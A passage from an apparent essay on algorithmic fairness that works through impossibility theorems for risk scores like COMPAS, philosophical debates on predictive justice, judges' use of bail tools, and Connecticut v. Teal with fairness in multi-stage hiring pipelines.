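The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people who will not reoffend and y the average score of those who will. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who reoffend. Ten people with a score of 0.3, for instance, contribute 3 to the total and include 3 reoffenders. Dividing by the size of the group gives:

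(1 − p)x + py = p

This rearranges to x = [p/(1 − p)](1 − y). With a base rate of 50 percent, x equals 1 − y. With a base rate of 30 percent, x equals three-sevenths of 1 − y. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so both equations hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. If reoffenders average 0.6 in both groups, people who will not reoffend must average 0.4 in the first group and about 0.17 in the second.

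When the base rates are equal, the two equations become one and the conflict disappears. A tool can then meet all the conditions, although a careless one can still treat the groups differently. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method that nearly meets all three conditions must be close to one of the two exceptions. A court therefore cannot avoid the conflict by accepting small departures from each condition.

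### What the theorems leave open

These results concern groups. A single defendant has a score but no error rate, so we cannot use the results to determine whether that score wrongs the defendant. Some objections to individual scores would remain even if error rates were equal. Jorgensen (2021) points out in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* that a risk score is based on how often other people with similar features got into trouble. Some judges and philosophers think that using such a score to detain someone violates a right to be treated as an individual.

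Jorgensen interprets this right as a claim to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. In Jorgensen's view, the state may use statistical predictions if people can know which factors count against them and can deliberately avoid those factors, but it may not impose extra burdens because of unchosen traits or signs of social disadvantage. Jorgensen concludes that this rules out the most common uses of risk tools in bail decisions. If Jorgensen is right, each defendant has a claim about the evidence used against them, even when the tool performs well on average. A judge cannot meet that claim by adjusting one score, because meeting it requires changing which factors the tool uses or what the law allows courts to do with them.

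The theorems also leave out what happens to people after they are flagged. Chouldechova analyzes a simple rule under which flagged defendants get a longer penalty than everyone else. Among people who will not reoffend, the gap between the two groups' average penalties equals the difference between the longer and shorter penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. Suppose that in the worked example flagged defendants spend 30 days in jail and the others spend none. People in group A who will not reoffend then spend an average of 9 days in jail, compared with about 3.9 days in group B. If flagged defendants instead receive help, such as drug treatment, the same error rates mean that more people in group A receive help they did not need. Narayanan also mentions the burden on communities where many people are in jail, which error rates among defendants cannot capture.

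Someone still has to decide which test a tool may fail, and public opinion is one possible guide. For *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 85 people about a hypothetical system for detecting cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88 percent accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78 percent accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three final systems: one with 88 percent accuracy for both races, one with 83 percent for both, and one with 88 percent for Race A and 78 percent for Race B.

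When the separate models did equally well, or the question gave no figures for them, participants preferred equal accuracy. When the separate models differed, participants tended to think the system that kept the difference was fairer. This is surprising, because 88 percent for everyone would be better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Perhaps participants doubted that such a system was possible.

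The survey is weak evidence about COMPAS. Tong and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for base rates because they thought base rates would confuse people. A missed cancer is also a different kind of harm from a needless month in jail. The researchers recruited participants through an engineering department, graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn, so the answers may not reflect what the wider public thinks. Their two accounts of the effect of training data are also hard to reconcile. They report that participants were especially willing to keep differences that matched an imbalance in the data, but also that participants accepted differences less readily when they blamed unbalanced data collection. We can most safely conclude that people judge a disparity partly by what they think caused it, which an error rate does not show.

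### Green's way out

Green argues that the conflict looks inescapable only because researchers treat everything around the decision as fixed. Even a perfect tool, which would meet every condition in the theorems, could lead to unequal rates of detention. In the worked example, it would flag only the 500 future reoffenders in group A and the 300 in group B. If judges detained everyone it flagged, they would jail half of group A and less than a third of group B without error. Green thinks Black defendants in the United States have higher rates of reoffending because of past and present discrimination, so even perfectly accurate detention would punish Black communities for conditions others imposed on them.

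Green suggests that governments reduce the difference in base rates by improving access to education, welfare and housing, and by decriminalizing conduct that they had criminalized to subjugate minorities. He also suggests making a high score less damaging by detaining fewer people or by responding to risk with support. According to Green, several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanors and non-violent felonies and saw no rise in reoffending. He cites research in which detention reduced crime in the short run but made defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect on crime.

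Either change would help in the worked example. If group A's base rate fell from 50 to 40 percent, with PPV and FNR unchanged, its false positive rate would fall from 30 to 20 percent, and the gap with group B would shrink from about 17 percentage points to about 7. If a flag meant 3 days in jail rather than 30, the average difference in jail time between the groups would fall from about 5 days to half a day, although the error rates would stay the same.

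*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), a reanalysis of the COMPAS data, gives some evidence that the remedy lies partly outside the model. It measures how long people went before reoffending, not only whether they did so within two years. Over short periods, it finds no racial disparity among people in the same risk group. It suggests that housing, employment and social support may affect what happens later, and that policies on these could help low-risk defendants in particular. This fits ProPublica's two-year figures, in which about 35 percent of Black defendants and 29 percent of white defendants whom COMPAS rated low risk were arrested again.

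Base rates also depend on what the records count. In ProPublica's data, the base rates for a new arrest of any kind were 51 and 39 percent, but for a violent offense they were about 14 and 9 percent. An arrest is also only a rough measure of crime. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in each group reoffend, but police arrest all 500 in group A and only 300 in group B. The recorded base rates will be 50 and 30 percent, as in the worked example, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Green believes that the gap in the United States partly reflects a real difference and not just policing. Where policing does explain part of a gap, a police department may be better placed to reduce it than a software company.

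### Whether a whole system can escape the arithmetic

A natural reply to Green is that a larger system still sorts people. After the judges, lawyers and appeals, some defendants are in jail and others are free. One can treat detention as the flag and draw up the same table of errors for the whole process. If base rates differ and the process is imperfect, Chouldechova's formula applies to it as it did to COMPAS. Kleinberg and colleagues made this point in 2016, writing that their conclusion holds whether an algorithm or "a system of human decision-makers" assigns the risk.

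Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, reach a related conclusion about the trade-off between a decision-maker's goals and fairness between groups. They treat a decision system as a rule that turns what is known about a person into a yes or a no, whatever its internal workings. The best available trade-offs depend on the population, how good or bad each result is for those involved, and the chosen measure of fairness, but not on the technical design. In one of their examples, a method with no access to the protected trait still applied different cut-offs to different groups.

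This reply refutes one version of the system view, because adding human reviewers to a risk score, or testing the final decision for fairness instead of the score, does not remove the conflict. It may also make the conflict harder to see, because a court, like a lender, cannot fill in the whole table for its own decisions.

But the reply does not refute most of Green's proposal. Wilms and Heitz take the population and the value of each result as given, while Green wants to change both. If housing policy lowers one group's base rate, the formula gives a smaller gap. If the court replaces jail with supervision or support, the gap matters less, and the support may itself prevent some reoffending. The system view's advantage over the model view is therefore its wider choice of remedies. A vendor can move a cut-off, while a legislature can also change the penalty and some of the conditions that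 produce crime. These remedies don't help a judge deciding a case now, who has to work with current base rates and penalties.

### The same score in different courtrooms

A tool's effects also depend on how judges respond to it. In 2011, Kentucky passed HB 463, which required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. Megan Stevenson's study, which Narayanan quotes, found that white defendants gained more because rural judges relaxed their bail practices more than city judges did, even though they all used the same tool.

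The starting point makes this harder to judge. Before the law, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely to be in jail before trial than urban and suburban defendants, according to a passage from Stevenson's study in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026). In an example that keeps this gap but invents the other numbers, rural judges had been jailing 28 percent of low-risk defendants and city judges 20 percent, and the score led both to jail 18 percent. The rural defendants are 90 white people and 10 Black people, and the city defendants are 50 of each. The share of white defendants in jail falls from about 25 percent to 18, and the share of Black defendants from about 21 percent to 18. The drop is about twice as large for white defendants, but only because a larger share of them had faced the harsher judges.

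Now suppose the city judges ignore the score and keep jailing 20 percent. The detention rate is then 19.7 percent for Black defendants and 18.7 percent for white defendants, although no judge has treated anyone differently because of race. Only someone who combines the records of both places can see the gap. The vendor cannot close it by improving the score, and the judges in one place cannot close it alone without knowing what the judges in the other do. The state's courts or legislature could set a common practice.

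A better score would not remove the effect of judges' uneven overrides either. Albright (2023) found that these overrides caused recommendations for lenient bail to widen the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. Judges' response to a tool can also change over time. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan 2024), citing Stevenson's work, reports that Kentucky judges' use of the tool rose sharply and then, as officials' support for it waned, fell just as sharply. Virginia judges also changed their sentencing when they first received risk scores, but later relied on them less.

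Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large criminal courts, where pretrial hearings typically last about five minutes. The judges used the scores selectively, often to justify punitive decisions when they faced heavy caseloads or public scrutiny. Interviews cannot establish how often this happens, but it matters for audits because a score can be accurate and calibrated even if judges cite it mainly when it supports what they already wanted to do. According to a 2022 count that Esthappan cites, tools of this kind were in use across eleven states and in 228 counties elsewhere.

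Judges are sometimes right to override a risk score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study in which judges followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, 70 percent of the time. It also reports that some judges do better than algorithmic recommendations. In a study of 62 judges, the better ones were less likely to release people facing violent charges, while the worse ones often jailed people with out-of-state addresses, even though such addresses did little to predict misconduct. Requiring every judge to follow the score would prevent both good and bad overrides. With so few judges in the study, it is too early to say whether this would do more good than harm.

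Researchers have begun to evaluate risk tools through the decisions judges make. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a randomized trial in Utah to assess and improve the Public Safety Assessment, accounting for all the information judges had when they decided. But the recorded decision does not fully show what happens to the defendant. In that study, "release" means that the judge required no cash bail, so a "released" defendant may stay in jail because immigration officials want to begin deportation proceedings or because the defendant needs a psychiatric evaluation.

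## Whether a prediction can be unjust apart from its use

A risk score harms a defendant only when someone acts on it. Philosophers disagree about whether the score, or the model that produced it, can be unjust before anyone uses it. The answer affects who has to correct the injustice. If a model can be unjust by itself, its developers must answer for it even when they have no say in decisions based on it. If only decisions can be unjust, developers mainly owe decision-makers good information.

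### Predictive justice

In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) argue that predictions themselves can be unjust. They place their view between "maximalists", who would build just societies and forget about abstract criteria for algorithms, and "minimalists", who would have engineers focus on performance and leave social costs to policymakers. They hold that engineers have their own moral duty concerning how well a model works for different groups.

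Their principle is that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups "without a disproportionate decline in its performance for systematically advantaged groups". This does not require equal performance. Suppose a developer can choose among three speech-recognition models, with these invented error rates:

| Model | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
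|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 20% |
| B | 7% | 12% |
| C | 11% | 11% |

Model A fails, because switching to B would lower the disadvantaged group's error rate by 8 percentage points and raise the other group's by only 1. A rule of equal error rates would require C, and so would Barsotti and Koçer's aim of minimizing the highest error rate. Under Lazar and Stone's principle, the developer may be able to keep B, because switching to C would raise the advantaged group's error rate by 4 points and lower the disadvantaged group's by only 1. The principle does not specify how large an increase is disproportionate.

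Improving predictions for one group may not make them worse for anyone else. Black, Koepke and colleagues, quoted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, report that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) points out that giving a minority group more weight in the training data can make a model more accurate for that group without making it less accurate for others. Extra weight may help if the model did worse for the group because it mainly learned the majority's patterns, but it cannot supply information that nobody recorded.

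Lazar and Stone offer a backward-looking and a forward-looking reason for the principle. Sensors, censuses, medical research and computer vision have long been designed around better-off people, and so work better for them. Giving priority to disadvantaged groups helps to remedy this. It also keeps developers from contributing to or sharing habits of thought that sustain the injustice. Both reasons depend on the empirical claim that technology and research serve better-off people best, so the principle would have much less force in a society where that was false.

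A breach is worse if the avoidable shortfall is larger or its cause is more objectionable. Exam-monitoring software that works less well for people with darker skin, partly because lighter skin is the default for cameras, is more unjust than a model whose errors differ between groups because of an innocent statistical pattern. It is also worse for a government or a large technology company to endorse an unjust model than for an individual or a small contractor to do so.

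Lazar and Stone give three reasons for judging predictions separately from decisions. A court that defends a decision by citing a prediction argues in a circle if the prediction counts as good only because it leads to that decision. Developers who ignore the distinction may also shape predictions to serve political ends. And if they adjust a model to bring about their own idea of a just society, they may bypass the democratic process.

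They therefore recommend testing a model at a range of reasonable cut-offs and letting whoever has authority over the decision choose the cut-off. This reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because judging which cut-offs are reasonable for bail requires some view about when to jail people.

### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that a model can perform worse for one group without being unfair to anyone. In his example, each person randomly receives a coin and then a place in one of two rooms. Every coin has a label giving its chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the chance is above 50 percent. The coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

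| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |

The algorithm makes twice as many mistakes in room B because the coins there have closer to a 50 percent chance of landing heads, which makes them harder to predict. Statisticians call this problem *infra-marginality*, meaning that a group's error rates depend on how many clear cases it contains, even when the algorithm treats borderline cases identically across groups.

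Hedden lists eleven proposed statistical criteria for fairness. The algorithm violates all of them except calibration, although it uses only the relevant information and nobody could design a better one. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness. The impossibility theorems don't apply here, because they require base rates to differ and half the coins in each room land heads.

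Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and does not claim that rooms are like races. The argument concerns only unfairness to someone because of the group they belong to.

Lazar and Stone reply that the example leaves out everything that would make the difference unjust. The difference has an innocent cause, neither room's occupants suffer from background injustice, and nothing depends on the predictions. They argue that the difference would start to seem unfair if people played repeatedly for real benefits and burdens, and more so if society already mistreated the people in one room. Hedden anticipates part of this reply and answers that adding payoffs would not make the algorithm treat anyone differently because of their room.

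The two positions are closer than they seem. Even if the people in room B were oppressed, Hedden's algorithm would satisfy Lazar and Stone's principle, because nobody could predict those coins more accurately. But suppose the labels in room B have faded, and the algorithm gives everyone there a 50 percent chance of heads. The scores are still calibrated, since half the coins land heads, but guesses based on them will be correct for only 10 of the 20 people on average, while someone who read the labels with a magnifying glass could get 12 right.

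If the people in room B are disadvantaged and the magnifying glass is cheap, the algorithm is unjust under Lazar and Stone's principle. A calibration test would not detect the problem. Hedden thinks calibration is probably not enough for fairness, so he could agree that something is wrong, though he might blame whoever neglected the labels.

Others dispute Hedden's reliance on calibration or on his coin example. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people do not always consider ordinary hiring unfairly biased when it lacks calibration, and that there is no apparent reason to judge algorithms differently. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarizes a reply to Hedden. The reply's central claim is that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints.

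### Evidence that depends on injustice

Two models can make similar errors but seem unequally fair because of the evidence they use. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two police systems. One uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. The other uses evenly spaced cameras to find suspects after someone reports a violent crime. Both send police to minority neighborhoods more often, so innocent people there face more mistaken stops. Loi and colleagues find the first system less fair, and argue that Lazar and Stone's principle cannot explain why, since both systems operate in the same unjust society.

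They propose testing whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar society without the injustice. Footage of a robbery would still be informative, but records of where crime happened mostly would not be if segregation and lack of investment explain why crime clusters. Even in that society, the records could help predict pickpocketing at a busy station. When evidence fails this test, the police should be more cautious about using it to punish people or restrict their freedom.

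This proposal attributes the problem partly to the prediction and partly to its use. It is hard to apply because no dataset records where crime would happen in a just society.

### The case against unjust predictions

Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, deny that a prediction model as such can be fair or unfair. They argue that a prediction has no effect until someone uses it, and that people can use the same prediction in different ways. Their example is a bank that earns α if a borrower repays, loses β if the borrower defaults, and could earn γ by investing the money elsewhere. If p is the chance of repayment, lending is the more profitable choice when:

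p > (β + γ)/(α + β)

Suppose α is 20, β is 70 and γ is 2. The bank then needs a repayment chance above 72/90, or 80 percent, which is the cut-off Jamila missed. If a higher interest rate raised α to 35 and changed nothing else, the threshold would fall to 72/105, or about 69 percent. Jamila would then get the loan with the same predicted repayment chance of 70 percent. A bank can also change the approval or error rates of different groups by giving them separate cut-offs, again without changing the model.

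The example shows that a score does not determine a decision, but it leaves open whether a score can itself be unjust. Some philosophers think people can wrong others by what they believe. Hedden mentions the Black historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner at a club in 1995 when a woman gave him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Her assumption that he was staff may be objectionable even apart from her request.

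Lazar and Stone relate predictive justice to this idea of wrongful belief. Scantamburlo and colleagues set that debate aside and treat an unjust belief like a decision rule in someone's mind, so they do not refute the idea.

A model has no beliefs, so Lazar and Stone must direct their criticism at whoever endorses it. But if a company trains a face-recognition model that works badly for people with darker skin and deletes it unused, it is hard to say whom the company has wronged. Their principle is more convincing when a company releases a model for others to use in ways it cannot foresee. Critics can then object to the model's poor performance for disadvantaged groups without first studying each use.

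A model can also meet their principle and still be used in an unfair policy. *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* describes a program that uses unbiased predictions but burdens innocent members of some racial groups more heavily to make the public safer overall. Improving the model would not settle the dispute with defenders of such programs, who answer that the same communities gain the most from lower crime.

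### The category-error argument

Narayanan goes further and suggests that asking whether an algorithm is fair is a category error. The question may be about the statistical properties of one component, from which we can learn little about what happens to people, or about the whole decision process, which nobody can assess by examining the algorithm alone. Researchers who leave out the organization to get a tidy technical problem fall into what Andrew Selbst and co-authors call the *framing trap*.

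Hiring is one of Narayanan's main examples. Some employers assess applicants through one-way video interviews, or through games that record how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent test of whether its product works. Journalists found that one video tool, Retorio, gave the same recording much higher scores after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses.

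A hiring tool that scored applicants at random could pass a bias audit. Narayanan thinks it would still demean them by making them perform for a machine. Employers mostly use these tools for lower-paid work such as retail and call centers, so the burden falls mainly on people with low incomes. An audit of a single tool cannot detect that pattern.

Welfare agencies have used automated systems to accuse people of fraud, often based on flawed data and with no chance to appeal. Equalizing error rates would not have given the falsely accused a way to appeal. In other cases, such as Amazon's same-day delivery, people disagree about how much of a gap a company must close. Narayanan thinks a remedy the public finds unacceptable in such cases will meet fierce resistance, however good the philosophical argument for it, so he wants scholars to try to change public opinion.

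Narayanan also lists cases where criticizing the algorithm did some good. Amazon scrapped a gender-biased résumé screener, Facebook changed its ad targeting, and British police revised a tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighborhoods. "Category error" is therefore too strong if it means that nobody can sensibly call a model unfair. The cases better support the weaker claim that studying a model's statistics often misses the main harm. Even the hiring example is partly a criticism of the model, since a tool that cannot predict job performance is bad in any organization.

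As an alternative, Narayanan proposes studying *algorithmic bureaucracies*, organizations in which officials set goals, policies turn those goals into rules or models, and staff and software apply them to individual cases. In a traditional agency, officials often discover what they value by choosing between concrete policies. A machine-learning model must be given an explicit goal in advance, and engineers may end up supplying it. Narayanan says that algorithms for allocating donated organs have put saving the most lives or years of life ahead of other moral considerations, apparently with little public debate.

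Studying the whole organization can also change which question seems urgent. Stevenson and Mayson, whose work Narayanan describes, asked people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various periods in jail. They concluded that even short detention is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence for setting bail policy, but if the conclusion is right, equalizing COMPAS's error rates would still leave courts detaining people without sufficient reason.

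Lazar and Stone share Narayanan's worry that engineers will make political choices without authority. They respond by giving engineers a narrow duty, while Narayanan wants public debate about the values behind a model. A weakness of public debate is that a majority may be content with a policy that wrongs a minority.

### The right to be treated as an individual

Even if voters approved a bail algorithm with equal error rates for every group, a defendant could invoke the right to be treated as an individual. That right concerns the evidence the state may use against one person, so no group statistic can satisfy it. Adding variables narrows the comparison to people more like the defendant, but the evidence still comes from other people.

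Jorgensen interprets the right as permitting some statistical predictions. Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”*, draws on Jorgensen's work but objects more strongly to predictive punishment, arguing that it conflicts with negative retributivism, roughly the view that the state may punish only the guilty, and no more than they deserve. A longer sentence for a defendant rated high-risk adds punishment for something the person has not done, even if the scores are made fairer.

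The objection is strongest when a state punishes someone. A bank that refuses a loan is not punishing the applicant, and it can hardly estimate anyone's risk without looking at how other borrowers behaved. Loi and colleagues also doubt that predicting someone's behavior denies their agency, since environment and character influence what people do.

Loi and colleagues compare a risk tool based on income and ZIP code with one based on stress hormones and heart rate. They think many people would find the second less troubling, although nobody chooses their hormone levels. If so, Jorgensen's objection to unchosen traits needs refining, but they offer no survey to support their guess.

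### Applicants with the same risk and different histories

Treating people as individuals also requires deciding when two of them are alike. *Proceed with Caution* (Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, 2021) describes a mortgage model that accurately predicts default. The model treats two applicants with the same predicted risk alike, though one is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare, and the other has not suffered a similar disadvantage.

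Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that this violates the requirement to treat like cases alike, because injustice explains one applicant's risk but not the other's. *Fairness Through Awareness* uses a distance measure to define how different two applicants are, and that measure would have to account for this history.

Removing race from the data does not solve the problem. American lenders once refused loans in many Black neighborhoods, a practice called redlining. Those neighborhoods are now hotter because they have more pavement and fewer trees, so a model could pick up the effects of past discrimination even from local temperatures. Removing race also makes it harder for staff to see how injustice has affected the results. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want people who rely on models to think about which cases are really similar, gather more information, and suspend judgment when the evidence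 is too uncertain.

These duties apply to individual cases, as the output view requires, but the lender cannot fulfill them by correcting the score, which is already accurate. What the lender should do next is less clear. If it approves an ordinary mortgage and the single mother cannot keep up the payments, she could lose the house. Cheaper credit or public childcare might help, but a lender can offer only the credit, and it might lose money on the loan.

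### Judging a path of change

Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks, in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, argue that fairness tests go wrong when they use fixed records from a single institution. They describe a model by Liu and colleagues in which today's loans affect tomorrow's credit scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that repaying a loan raises a score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A lender relaxes its cut-off for a disadvantaged group to equalize approval rates. Those rates look equally fair on the first day whether 80 percent or 60 percent of the extra borrowers go on to repay, but the borrowers' average score rises by 20 points in the first case and falls by 10 in the second.

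People also change their behavior in response to a rule. In work on university admissions, Lipton and two co-authors required a model to select women and men at equal rates without access to applicants' gender. The model gave higher scores to applicants in subfields with more women. This hurt women in male-dominated subfields and gave everyone a reason to misreport their interests.

In a simulated job market where only some employers tried to hire equally, disadvantaged applicants moved toward those employers and the workforce became segregated. Those employers could still look no better than the others by the usual measure, even though they hired far more disadvantaged people.

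Fairness measures that conflict now may become compatible over time. In a labor-market model by Hu and Chen, a temporary policy that considers group membership leads to a lasting balance that group-blind rules can maintain.

The philosopher Jon Elster thinks such effects are too hard to foresee. He would judge a procedure by whether it removes known obstacles to good decisions, such as prejudice, and would usually accept the results. Fazelpour and colleagues reply that good procedures sometimes produce results that someone should overturn, so people must still watch the outcomes. They propose judging the whole path of change, including how it unfolds and how robust it is. They acknowledge that forecasts of such paths depend heavily on their assumptions. The proposal is therefore a better argument for a duty to monitor and revise policies than for a duty to choose the right path in advance.

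### Dividing duties by role

The system view assigns duties to many people, and a critic can object that this leaves no one responsible. A vendor can blame the agency, the agency can blame its staff, and the staff can blame the software. Narayanan describes vendors who promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print that requires a human to make the final decision.

Defenders of the system view can reply by dividing the duties by role. Scantamburlo and colleagues set out a detailed division for group fairness:

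| Role | What this person decides | What this person must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker, such as a bank manager | The fairness measure, the cut-offs, and how much profit to give up for fairness | The outcome to predict and the groups to compare |
| Prediction-modeler, such as a software company | How to estimate each person's probability as accurately as possible | The model, its performance, how its scores match real probabilities in each group, and how those probabilities are spread within each group |

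The decision-maker bears final responsibility for fairness but needs the modeler's figures to choose suitable cut-offs, and the modeler cannot produce them without knowing which groups to compare. If a bank never named the groups, or the software company that built its model never supplied the figures, an investigator can identify who failed.

Under Lazar and Stone's principle, a company that finds its model works avoidably badly for a disadvantaged group should improve the model, even if no client asks, rather than only disclose the gap. In practice, the company must measure performance by group to disclose or fix a gap. A regulator could also require companies to fix avoidable gaps because those gaps may cause harm, without deciding whether an unused prediction can be unjust.

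Dividing duties between a modeler and a decision-maker does not cover wrongs that arise across institutions, such as Jamila's exclusion by every lender or the uneven effects of Kentucky's bail tool. The objection that nobody has the duty is correct for these wrongs until a regulator or legislature makes it someone's job to look for them.

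## Connecticut v. Teal and fairness in multi-stage selection

Employers rarely choose people in one step. A test or résumé screen removes some applicants, an interview removes more, and a manager picks from those who are left. Computer scientists call a sequence like this a *pipeline*. One step can shut out many members of a group that does well overall, and steps that each look acceptable can together produce a bad result for a group. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a good overall result for a group excuses a step that shuts out many of its members.

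### The test for welfare supervisors

Winnie Teal and three colleagues, all Black, served for almost two years as provisional supervisors in a Connecticut welfare agency. To keep the jobs, they had to pass a written test, which 329 candidates took in December 1978. All four failed and sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination, arguing that the test excluded a disproportionate share of Black candidates and was not related to the job.

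The state had set the pass mark at 65, apparently to reduce the test's effect on Black candidates, who scored 6.7 points lower on average than white candidates. About a month before the trial, it promoted 46 of the people who had passed, considering their past work, their supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. The appeals court said the state had also used an affirmative-action program to ensure a significant number of minority supervisors, a description the state disputed.

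| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, among all who took the test | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

Bernard McGovern, representing Connecticut at the U.S. Supreme Court, acknowledged that one component of the selection process had an adverse impact on Black candidates, but argued that the process as a whole, the "bottom line", did not. Most federal courts that had considered this defense had accepted it, according to *Appearance of Justice and the Bottom Line Defense* (Lasker, 1990), a critique of the ruling.

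The Supreme Court rejected the defense by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan's majority opinion relied on the wording of Title VII, which forbids practices that would deprive "any individual" of employment opportunities. Someone who fails an irrelevant test loses the chance to compete, and promoting another person of the same race does not restore that chance. Brennan cited an earlier case about a company that refused to hire women with preschool children. The Court had treated that rule as sex discrimination, unless the job truly required it, even though women held 75 to 80 percent of the positions.

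The ruling did not make the test unlawful. Connecticut could still win by showing that the test measured skills a welfare supervisor needs.

Justice Lewis Powell replied in dissent that the majority had misunderstood how disparate-impact claims work. The plaintiff in such a case shows that the process rejected a disproportionate number of people in her group, and the court infers that she was probably a victim of its unfairness, without requiring proof that anyone meant to harm her. Powell thought that if she may use group figures from one step to prove discrimination, the employer must be allowed to answer with group figures for the whole process.

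Four white employees had joined the suit, relying on a state law that required promotion tests to be job related. If the test was unrelated to the job, the 53 white candidates who failed it had the same reason to complain as the 22 Black candidates who did. Under Title VII, only the Black candidates could demand a justification, because only their group had a lower pass rate. Powell was therefore right that the Title VII claim depends on a group comparison. But it may be that the comparison determines only who can demand a justification, and that the wrong is losing a job to an unjustified test. Connecticut's law protected against that wrong without comparing groups.

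Powell also warned that the ruling might lead employers to drop tests or pay for expensive studies to defend them, and that state and local governments short of money might simply hire by quota. Employers could also avoid the ruling by combining the test with other factors in a single decision, since a court would then look only at the final figures. Had Connecticut done that, it could have promoted only six or seven Black candidates, instead of eleven, and still matched the white promotion rate.

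Software makes it easier to get around the ruling this way, because a model can combine a test, a résumé and an interview into one score. A combined score can let an applicant make up for a weak test with a strong interview. But if the model gives the test enough weight, an applicant who does badly on it has little more chance than she would under a pass mark.

### Steps that pass separately and fail together

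The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the guidelines' *four-fifths rule*, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as a sign of adverse impact if it is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 2024). The test in *Teal* failed this rule because the ratio was 68 percent.

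The rule is only a rough guide. A smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on only a few people.

A selection process can break the four-fifths rule even when every step meets it. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job with three screening steps. Each step passes 80 percent of the group A applicants who reach it and 68 percent of the group B applicants, a ratio of 0.85.

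| | Group A remaining | Group B remaining | Ratio for this step | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | | 1.00 |
| After the résumé screen | 800 | 680 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| After the online test | 640 | 462 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| After the interview | 512 | 314 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

The overall ratio is the product of the ratios at each step, here 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.61. To keep the overall ratio at 0.8, three equal steps would each need a ratio of at least 0.93, and five would each need about 0.96.

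If three companies each supply one step, each can truthfully advertise that its product satisfies the four-fifths rule. Even if one of them passed both groups at equal rates, the overall ratio would rise only to 0.72, still below four-fifths. The employer would have to improve at least two steps, or find one that favors group B. Only someone who sees the whole pipeline can know this, so the duty to check the overall ratio has to fall on the employer or on a regulator with access to its records.

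The guidelines tell agencies to start with the total selection process. If it shows adverse impact, the employer should then examine each component. If it doesn't, the agencies will usually take no action over individual components. Connecticut cited this policy in its defense, but Brennan answered that it concerned only when agencies choose to act, and that the agencies had expressly left the legal question open.

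### Individual fairness in a pipeline

For an employer with a fixed number of places to fill, the individual fairness condition that applied to Jamila's loan becomes:

|P(u) − P(v)| ≤ d(u, v)

P(u) is the chance that the employer selects person u, and d(u, v) is again the distance between persons u and v, measured here for the purpose of the job.

Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento studied what happens when people combine systems that each meet this condition. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) summarizes their results, which depend on how the systems are combined. When a system classifies people repeatedly for the same task, unfairness builds up slowly. Suppose one candidate has an 80 percent chance of passing each of three steps and another has a 75 percent chance. Their chances of passing all three are about 51 and 42 percent. The gap grows from 5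 points to 9, and it cannot exceed 15 points, the sum of the gaps at each step.

When two tasks compete for the same people, there is no such limit. For example, an employer might bid equally to show a job advertisement to two equally qualified engineers, one of whom has just had a baby. A company selling baby clothes has good reason to bid more for the new parent. If it always outbids the employer, the new parent never sees the job, even though each advertiser gave equal treatment to people who were alike for its purposes.

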